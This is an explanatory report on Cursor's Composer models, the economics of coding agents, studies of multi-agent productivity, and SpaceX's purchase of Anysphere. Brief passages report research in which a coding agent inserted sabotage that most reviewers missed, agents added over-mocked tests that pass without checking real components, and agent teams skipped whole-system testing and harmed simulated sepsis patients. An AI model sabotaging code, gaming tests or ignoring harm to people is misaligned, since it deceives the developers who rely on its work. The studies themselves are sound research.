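Anthropic had already shown that it would restrict a customer's access to its models. In June 2025 the rival editor Windsurf announced that Anthropic had sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to van Klinken (2025) in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)*. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion, but nobody had confirmed the purchase, and it later fell through.

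Windsurf stopped offering these Claude models to free users and to people trying its paid plan. They could still use Claude in Windsurf by entering a key from their own Anthropic account and paying Anthropic separately. Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 on the day it came out. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the coding agent Devin all seemed to have it, according to The American Bazaar.

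Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

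Cursor gained from this in the short run, since it had the newest Claude and Windsurf didn't. Cursor also competed with Claude Code by then, but Anthropic kept supplying it, so competing with Anthropic's coding product evidently wasn't enough to lose access. Anthropic objected to the prospect of another AI laboratory owning one of its customers. But it had acted on press reports alone, which would worry any company whose product needed Claude.

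### Choosing Kimi K2.5 as a base

Anysphere released the first Composer model in October 2025 and said it performed between the best open models and the leading commercial ones. Composer 2 followed in March 2026, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Anysphere made it.

Cursor built its model by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than if it used them all.

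Anysphere chose Kimi after testing how well candidate models predicted the company's own code, knew programming and tracked changing information. It also considered how efficiently it could run each model.

In the first stage, continued pretraining, the model kept learning to predict the next token in a large collection of text, mostly code. Most of this training used passages of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long jobs, and a final phase used examples of particular coding tasks.

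The team used a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, to test whether better prediction of code leads to a better agent. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put all three through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better earned more reward afterwards.

### Training Composer inside Cursor

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. For Composer 2 it worked roughly like this:

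1. The training system picked a coding task and opened the project on a virtual machine.
2. The model attempted the task several times, using Cursor's tools to search, edit and run commands.
3. The system scored each attempt for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice.
4. It adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely, and never used the same task again.

The fourth step compares the scores of different attempts at the same task. Many training methods also divide the score differences by how widely the group's scores vary, but Anysphere deliberately left this out. Suppose three attempts in one group score 1 and the fourth fails and scores 0. In another group, three attempts score 1 and the fourth, correct but slightly untidy, scores 0.99. The division would penalize the untidy attempt exactly as much as the failed one.

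Some of the scoring penalized habits that annoy users, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the model also began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes used none of its tools except the terminal. The team says it occasionally added rewards in response to behaviour like this.

Anysphere also wanted quick answers to easy requests without cutting hard jobs short. It subtracted a penalty from the reward:

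C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, such as tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort subtract 2 points, while three more units on a job that has already used 24 subtract only about 0.6. An agent therefore loses much more by wasting effort on a typo than by running one more test near the end of a long migration.

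The team also trained Composer to write the summaries that replace the older part of a long conversation. The final reward for each job also applied to the summaries Composer wrote during it. A summary that dropped a vital detail tended to lead to a failed job, so the model learned to write better ones. Anysphere found that this led to fewer errors and used fewer tokens than asking for a summary with a separate prompt.

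Anysphere trained Composer in a close copy of Cursor. It ran a second deployment of Cursor's servers, and the virtual machines came from the same system that runs its cloud agents. With Composer, Anysphere could finally claim the advantage of a model matched to its own harness.

### How good was Composer 2?

The technical report compares Composer 2 with its base and with the leading commercial models. Scores in brackets are the ones that a model's own maker reported:

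| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Opus 4.6, high effort | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Anysphere used Cursor's harness to get most of the unbracketed scores, but Opus's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench is Claude Code's score from the public leaderboard.

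Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 on CursorBench but lost to GPT-5.4 on all three tests. It scored 25 points higher than Kimi on CursorBench, but less than one point above the score Moonshot reported for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of bugs from public projects in several programming languages. The extra training seems to have helped most with the kind of work Cursor's users do, in the harness they use.

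Anysphere has a reasonable case for using its own benchmark, CursorBench. The tasks come from its engineers' sessions, and the median change is 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The requests are also shorter and vaguer than SWE-bench's. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent receives the code and the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a build tool that had translated the code in a way that let an old error survive from one attempt to the next.

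But Anysphere wrote the test, chose the base model partly for how well it predicted Anysphere's own code, and then trained that model in the harness used for the test. Teams with different code and habits might see a smaller gain.

There is better evidence that the reinforcement learning taught the model something new. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. If it only improved consistency, the average score would rise while the best score from several attempts stayed about the same. In Anysphere's tests, both rose throughout training.

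### How users discovered the Chinese base

When Anysphere launched Composer 2 on 19 March, its announcement didn't mention Kimi. According to VentureBeat, the company presented the model as evidence that it was a serious AI research lab and did more than put an editor around other companies' models.

A developer known as Fynn identified the base model within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages and lets its owner read them. One outgoing request contained the model's identifier. Others pressed Anysphere for an explanation.

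Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed that the company had started from Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports his statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Anysphere's own training. Cofounder Aman Sanger admitted that the announcement should have mentioned Kimi from the start. The technical report, published later that month, names Kimi.

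It was also unclear at first whether Anysphere had permission to use Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot confirmed that it did in a statement on 20 March, reproduced in Willison (2026), which congratulated the Cursor team and described an authorised commercial partnership. Anysphere used Kimi through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. Because Fireworks ran the model, choosing Composer didn't in itself send a customer's code to Moonshot.

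Robinson's figure supports the claim that Anysphere did substantial work, but the share of computing doesn't show where the model's abilities came from. The model's design and most of its general knowledge, including its command of ordinary language, came from Moonshot's quarter. Anysphere used its three quarters to make the model much better at one job. The announcement left out Moonshot's part, which customers would have needed to know about to judge whether Anysphere could build a leading model without help.

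### What a job cost with Composer 2

The case for Composer 2 was based on price. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) lists it at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens at launch. That month, Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, and GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15.

Take a fairly long job in which the model receives 2 million tokens and writes 100,000. Ignoring prompt caching, which would lower all three bills, the costs are:

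| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $1.00 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | $5.00 | $1.50 | $6.50 |
| Opus 4.6 | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |

The $20 of usage in Cursor's Pro plan would cover 16 of these jobs with Composer 2, three with GPT-5.4 or one with Opus.

Cursor couldn't match Anthropic's subsidised subscription price for Claude, but it could undercut that price with Composer, as long as Composer completed the job in a similar number of tokens and the developer was happy with the result. Someone who used a $200 Claude plan to its limits paid about 20 cents per dollar of usage, so the Opus job cost them $2.50. The Composer job cost a Pro customer at most $1.25, and an Ultra customer about 63 cents.

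Cursor's profit on such a job also no longer depended on Anthropic's prices, because Anysphere paid only for the machines and whatever it owed its partners. By April 2026 Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin, meaning revenue just exceeded the direct cost of providing the service. Sacra attributes this to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models. So the strategy was helping financially by the time Cursor 3 came out that month, though a slight margin leaves little to pay for engineers or for training the next model.

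### Composer 2.5

Anysphere released Composer 2.5 on 18 May at the same price. It used the same version of Kimi K2.5, but Anysphere's own share of the total computing was 85%, according to Handy AI (2026), in *Model Drop*. If Anysphere calculated both shares in the same way, the computing it used had risen from three times what Moonshot had put into the base model to nearly six times.

The extra training had a large effect in a test that Anysphere didn't design. In June, Amplifying listed these results from Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, all from the terminal version of Cursor and with Opus and GPT at medium effort:

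| Model | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 62.9 | $0.07 | 9 min |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | 62.9 | $0.44 | 7 min |
| Opus 4.7 | 61.2 | $1.47 | 8 min |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8 | $1.61 | 6 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.2 | $1.53 | 8 min |
| Composer 2 | 48.5 | $0.07 | 9 min |

Composer 2 scored below GPT-5.4, as it had in Anysphere's own tests. Composer 2.5 scored 14 points higher than Composer 2 and slightly above Opus 4.7. Both versions of Composer used the same base model, so the improvement must have come from Anysphere's training or from changes to the harness. This is stronger evidence of the company's skill than Anysphere's comparison of Composer 2 with Kimi.

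These scores date from before Artificial Analysis made its grading stricter in July, and Opus might have regained the lead at a higher effort setting. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* ranks Composer 2.5 third on the index when other harnesses are included.

The seven cents is also suspiciously low. DeepLearning.AI gives the price of cached input as $0.20 per million tokens, and Amplifying gives an average of 1.4 million tokens per task. Even if all those tokens had come from the cache, the task would have cost 28 cents. That is about a fifth of the cost with Opus, so Composer was clearly cheaper, but probably not 20 times cheaper.

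Many users would also have paid more than the standard price, because the fast version was the default for interactive work with the agent. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, the long job from the earlier example would cost $7.50, six times the standard price and more than GPT-5.4 had cost in March. Cursor 3 encouraged developers to run agents in the background, where the lower price is most useful because waiting another two minutes hardly matters.

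### Grok 4.5 and the move to SpaceX

Anysphere couldn't keep improving Kimi K2.5 indefinitely. When it announced Composer 2.5, it said it was working with SpaceX's AI unit to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total computing. SpaceX had the necessary computing power in its Colossus data centres and had been supplying some to Anysphere under a partnership announced in April.

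Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, after SpaceX had agreed to buy Anysphere. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* says SpaceX's AI unit trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It was available on all Cursor plans. According to NeuronFeed, Cursor called Grok 4.5 its "most powerful model yet" and the first it had built for more than software engineering.

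Anysphere contributed a record of how professional developers work with agents, which few AI laboratories have. According to a second NeuronFeed article, the training used trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Anysphere says it doesn't store or train on code from customers in Privacy Mode, which is on by default for enterprise teams, so the data presumably came from other users and from Anysphere itself.

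Elon Musk described the result as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Tests outside the two companies showed less favorable results. Handy AI's *Model Drop* on Grok 4.5 reports that the model scored 53% on DeepSWE 1.1, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, it was four and a half points behind Opus 4.8. That is close enough to make Musk's description arguable, but Anthropic was already selling a stronger model, Fable 5.

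Grok 4.5 was also more likely than the previous Grok to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its hallucination rate on a test by Artificial Analysis rose from 25% to 54%. A coding agent can often catch a wrong guess by running a project's tests, but it may miss one that no test covers, such as a wrong guess about what an outside service does.

Anysphere couldn't use its own benchmark to answer the critics because Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, so Anysphere withdrew those scores. The company had argued that a private benchmark avoids the leaks that spoil public ones, but this is true only while the code behind the benchmark stays out of the training data, which is harder to ensure when two companies train a model together.

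### Did Anysphere become less dependent?

By the summer of 2026, Anysphere relied on different companies for different models:

| Model in Cursor | Who made it | What Anysphere still needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued access, at a price the maker set |
| Composer 2 and 2.5 | Anysphere, starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Machines to run it on, and a newer base to start again from |
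| Grok 4.5 | SpaceX's AI unit, with Anysphere | SpaceX's computing power |

Relying on Moonshot was much safer for Anysphere than relying on Anthropic. Moonshot can't take back weights it has already published, and it doesn't set a price for each token Composer uses. Anysphere would have needed Moonshot again only for a better base model, and Moonshot released a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July. Anysphere still had obligations to others because of the commercial partnership, but it had far more control over Composer than over Claude.

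The move to SpaceX gave Anysphere a chance to train a large model without building on anyone else's base model, something it probably couldn't have afforded to do alone. In exchange, Anysphere came to rely on a single company, SpaceX, for computing power. SpaceX was also developing its own coding agent and was about to buy Anysphere.

Anysphere still needed the suppliers it had wanted to escape. On Anysphere's own benchmark in July, Fable 5 scored almost ten points higher than Composer 2.5, so developers with the hardest jobs had good reason to keep choosing Claude. When OpenAI announced in August that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, Anthropic's cofounder Tom Brown said Anthropic would keep adding computing capacity for Cursor, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布将断供 Cursor 后，Anthropic 称继续增加算力支持 Cursor* (2026). By then Cursor belonged to a company with its own AI laboratory, a situation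 Anthropic had refused to accept with Windsurf.

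## Does running many coding agents at once produce more working software?

By 2026, coding agents were probably helping developers produce more software, though the amount of finished software grew much less than the amount of code. It is less clear that several agents help more than one does, because a person still has to check most of the work and there is little direct evidence comparing the two. There appears to be no published test of whether Cursor 3's Agents Window makes agents easier to manage, although a similar tool did well in a small experiment.

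### Early evidence on Cursor

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which developers worked with Cursor. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (uncertainty range 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

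The developers supervised the agent as it worked and, according to *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), accepted only 44% of the code the AI generated. The trial therefore can't show what happens when someone hands whole jobs to several newer agents. But it is a good reason to distrust developers' own impressions of how much faster they have become.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied Cursor's effect on whole projects. They compared 806 GitHub projects whose files showed that someone had set up Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects without it. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed over the same months. If output rose by 50% at a project with Cursor and by 10% at similar projects, only the excess would count as Cursor's effect.

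In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the increase had disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for suspicious code without running it, rose by 30%, and a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and further modelling suggested that they later slowed the projects down.

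More code brings more warnings, but complexity rose even after the researchers adjusted for the pace of work. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to large companies. The results also predate Cursor's cloud agents.

### METR's later results

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Uncertainty |
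|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the true improvement was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others.

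The trial had another problem that matters more for Cursor 3. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. An agent might need two hours for a job that a person could do in one, but if it takes only ten minutes of the developer's attention, the developer saves fifty minutes. A trial that measures time per task can miss this saving.

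METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. This may be because people use AI for jobs that are quick to do but wouldn't otherwise be worth doing. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

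### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from inside a company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The developers used Cursor until the firm dropped it in February 2026, and many used Claude Code from July 2025.

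Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of that rise might have happened without AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone, and their main estimate was a gain of 46%. Only about 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up over months of use. Two other statistical methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from chance.

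The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain.

Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore increased about twelvefold.

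The data come from one enthusiastic company with no limits on AI use, where developers chose when to start. They support the claim that agents help, but they don't show how many agents each person ran at once, so they don't distinguish the benefit of adding a second or third agent from that of using the first one well.

### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra code reached users. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because people in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises and agents that work alone:

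| Output | Level with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Agents that work alone are the closest of these tools to what Cursor 3 promotes. They raised commits from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, a further 17%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't publish a release themselves. The 30% rise in releases combines 10% from autocomplete and 20% from supervised agents, so it doesn't measure what autonomous agents add, though it is often quoted as the benefit of AI agents in general.

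The study covers public projects and leaves out Cursor's cloud agents. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store, and found more new apps overall but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

They explain the shrinking gains as a bottleneck. Each stage needs code from the previous stage and human effort, such as deciding what to build or checking a change. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If human effort stays fixed and code becomes unlimited, their model gives the largest possible gain at the next stage as

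(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when it receives 1% more code. Taking θ = 0.5 for illustration, the result is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Unlimited code would raise output at that stage by just 26%, unless agents also took over some of the human work.

### How many agents can one developer keep up with?

A simple example shows how review creates this limit. Suppose each agent finishes four pull requests a day. The developer has six hours a day for agents, and each pull request needs ten minutes to write the request and 30 minutes to review the result. The developer can then handle 360 ÷ 40 = 9 pull requests a day:

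| Agents | Pull requests they could produce | Developer time needed | Pull requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 h 40 min | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 h 20 min | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 h | 9 |
| 8 | 32 | 21 h 20 min | 9 |

The second agent doubles the output, the third adds one pull request, and the other five add nothing. If a third of the reviewed work is unusable, the developer merges six pull requests a day, however many agents are available.

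Halving the review time would raise the limit from 9 to 14. Longer jobs can also make more agents worthwhile. If each agent worked all day on one job that took an hour to specify and review, the developer could keep six agents busy. This is the strongest argument for Cursor 3, since its engineers expected jobs to get longer. The argument depends on review time growing more slowly than the time agents spend working.

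Experienced users seem to settle on running a few agents at a time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several agents. Eight usually ran three at a time, and most ran between two and four. They often started another agent because they were waiting for the first. One developer who ran five or six reported almost constantly answering questions or redirecting the agents.

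### What happened when reviewers fell behind?

At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The company relied on AI reviewers for much of the difference:

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
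| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People still commented on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 compared with 39.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. This suggests that obvious failures didn't become more common, but the measure would miss bugs that nobody had noticed and code that will be difficult to change next year. In the earlier Cursor study, the lasting damage was that code became harder to change.

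Developers who run many agents may review even less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. It found that another person reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, but the share fell below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people directing many agents. These contributors' review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents can't explain the whole gap.

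Human review is no guarantee either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Most of them missed it because they reviewed the code only minimally.

Agents can take over some checking by writing tests, but a passing test may prove little. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 in repositories set up for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. When agents changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for other commits. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that always accepts the card. A test of an online shop that used this mock would pass even if the real service rejected every order. Mocks are often sensible, so the difference doesn't prove that the agents' tests were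 worse, but a reviewer should check what a test actually ran.

### Rebuilding SQLite with groups of agents

Anysphere's most impressive demonstration of many agents working together avoided much of this review problem. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company had groups of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents received SQLite's 835 pages of documentation, but no source code, tests or internet access.

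The system had two kinds of agent, planners and workers. Planners repeatedly divided the goal until each part was small enough for a worker to program. A planner might separate sorting from the rest of the database, and a worker would then write only the sorting code. Because planners never wrote code and workers never planned, no agent had to keep both the whole project and the details of one function in its context window. Robbes and colleagues describe a study of 19 Cursor users that gives some independent support for dividing work. People who split up a task succeeded more often than those who handed all of it to the agent.

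Anysphere compared this system with an older one. Fortune (2026) described the web browser that the older system tried to build in January as buggy and incomplete. In the older system, two planners could unknowingly build the same component in different ways. With Grok 4.5, its agents made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, but they also ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, and Anysphere stopped the run. A high commit count can evidently be a sign that agents are getting in one another's way. In the new system, agents recorded design decisions in shared documents and a neutral agent settled conflicts. It had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

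Anysphere graded the databases on a large set of queries with known answers, which the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new system's runs scored 73% to 85%, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. All four of the new system's graded runs eventually reached 100%. The new system also produced much shorter code. With Fable 5 as the planner and Composer 2.5 as the worker, the code was 9,908 lines long, compared with 64,305 for the old system.

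The costs below are from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*:

| Planner | Worker | Cost | Graded formally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | No |

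Workers used most of the tokens, so the choice of worker model affected the total cost most. GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while Composer workers directed by Opus cost $411. The result was promising for Anysphere because it sold Composer, the cheaper worker, and could offer a rival's model as the planner.

But the experiment compared two groups of agents, so it can't show that a group does better than one agent. Anysphere calls some of the runs "solo", which seems to mean that one model filled both roles. A fair test would give a single agent the same model and budget and grade it on the same queries.

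SQLite was also an unusually suitable task. Its manual specified the result in detail, and a computer could check the answers to millions of queries. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had very probably seen it in training. Lin says that Anysphere hadn't yet examined in depth the code it published.

Another large project had similar advantages. According to The Decoder, 64 copies of a prerelease Fable 5 did most of the work of translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. The existing program defined what the new one should do. Most companies asking for a new feature have no such reference, so a person has to decide whether the result is right.

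### Why agents in a team may check less

Adding agents can also weaken the checking that a single agent would have done. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. All the agents used Anthropic's models.

In one job, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching the minimum of 27 cases without treating anyone unnecessarily would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases to meet the first goal and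 keeping costs under the limit.

With some models, teams caught far fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. With two weaker models it was five points or less. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

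The researchers used another model to read the agents' transcripts. Each agent on a team tended to focus on its own part and leave the whole program to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it was harming patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they knew. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis job, but they explained the news results less well.

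The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write a shared safety document. Having the agents review one another's work or giving them a group chat didn't reliably help.

These experiments measured how agents balanced safety against cost, so they don't show that teams write more faulty code in general. They also don't apply to every use of Cursor 3. Three agents fixing three unrelated bugs aren't a team in this sense, because each is responsible for a complete job. The risk is greater in Projects, where a coordinator divides one job among many subagents. A person or an agent then needs to test the combined result, as the developer in the online shop example did by sending a discounted order through both systems.

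### Does a better interface help?

The closest test of Cursor 3's design involved a different product, ParallelPilot, which Long and colleagues built after their interviews. It works alongside a developer's existing coding tools, helps plan around dependencies between tasks, logs each agent's work and shows which agents need attention.

Sixteen developers did comparable sets of short coding tasks with and without ParallelPilot, in varying order. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, on average. They also reported spending less effort keeping track of agents and switching between them. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup.

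This is good evidence that the right interface can help people manage agents, though the sample was small and the researchers were testing their own tool. Like ParallelPilot, the Agents Window shows agents in one place, but much of the gain may have come from ParallelPilot's planning feature. The tasks were also too short to show whether the benefit would last through weeks of work on a large codebase.

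The developers didn't feel significantly more in control with ParallelPilot, or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. The overview showed them which agent needed help, but they still had to understand its code before they could help. The researchers recommend that such tools also make it easy to return from the overview to the code. Cursor 3 has an advantage there, because it shows diffs in the same window as the agents and still includes the full editor.

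## What changed when SpaceX bought Cursor?

The purchase gave Anysphere the computing power and money to train large models, but it made Cursor part of a company that competed with Cursor's suppliers. OpenAI said it would withdraw its models, while Anthropic promised more capacity for Claude. OpenAI then postponed the withdrawal and in December 2026 agreed to keep supplying its models. At the end of the year, Cursor's users could still choose among the leading companies' models, but the newest plans made SpaceX's models much cheaper to use.

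### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

On 21 April 2026, 19 days after Cursor 3 came out, SpaceX (2026) announced that it was working with Anysphere on AI for coding and other office work. Anysphere had also given SpaceX the option, later that year, to either buy the company for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the joint work.

SpaceX would owe Anysphere $10 billion even if it didn't buy the company, so buying it would cost only $50 billion more. If SpaceX came to think Anysphere was worth less than $50 billion, it could pay the $10 billion and not buy it. Anysphere would then have stayed independent and received more than four times the $2.3 billion it had raised in its last funding round, in November 2025. Investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion in that round, about half the $60 billion purchase price.

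SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June, a few days after its shares began trading. The shares started at $135 and had passed $200 by the time Fortune (2026) reported the purchase. SpaceX was paying in shares, so the rise made Anysphere cheaper. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, the price was about 5% of SpaceX's value in April but only about 2% after the listing.

The purchase closed on 14 August. Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that SpaceX's accounts put the price at $42.5 billion and list another $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees' future work. More than a third of the combined cost therefore went towards keeping Anysphere's staff. The two amounts add up to more than $60 billion, perhaps because the accounts used a different day's share price.

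### What did each company gain?

When Cursor 3 came out, Zeff doubted that Anysphere could keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI unless it soon raised much more money. Its most expensive need was computing power, because it wanted to train a large model from scratch instead of starting from Kimi. SpaceX said its Colossus data centre had the computing power of a million H100s, Nvidia chips that many AI companies use for training.

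Another customer's contract suggests what this would have cost. Reflection, a startup that makes open-source AI, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month ($1.8 billion a year) from July 2026 through 2029 for part of the Colossus 2 data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Cursor's run rate in February was a little over $2 billion, and it spent most or all of its revenue on providing its service.

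Estimates of that spending differ. Sacra estimated a slightly positive gross margin for April, but its article on the purchase gives about −20%. At −20%, Cursor would spend $120 to serve customers who paid $100, before paying engineers or training models, and its losses would grow with its sales. Even with the better figure, Anysphere would have needed outside money for a large training run. It could have raised more from investors, but SpaceX offered both money and computers.

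SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, had the opposite problem. It had plenty of chips but few developers using its models. Tunguz measured the use of xAI's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They processed nearly 6 trillion tokens a week at their peak in 2025, but only 0.6 trillion by April 2026. OpenRouter's users can easily change models, so models probably gain and lose customers faster there than elsewhere.

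Cursor gave SpaceX a product that professional developers already used, along with records of how they edited code and worked with agents. SpaceX used those records to train Grok 4.5 before the purchase closed. SpaceX also gained a way to compete with Claude Code and Codex, and Fortune describes this as the main purpose of the deal.

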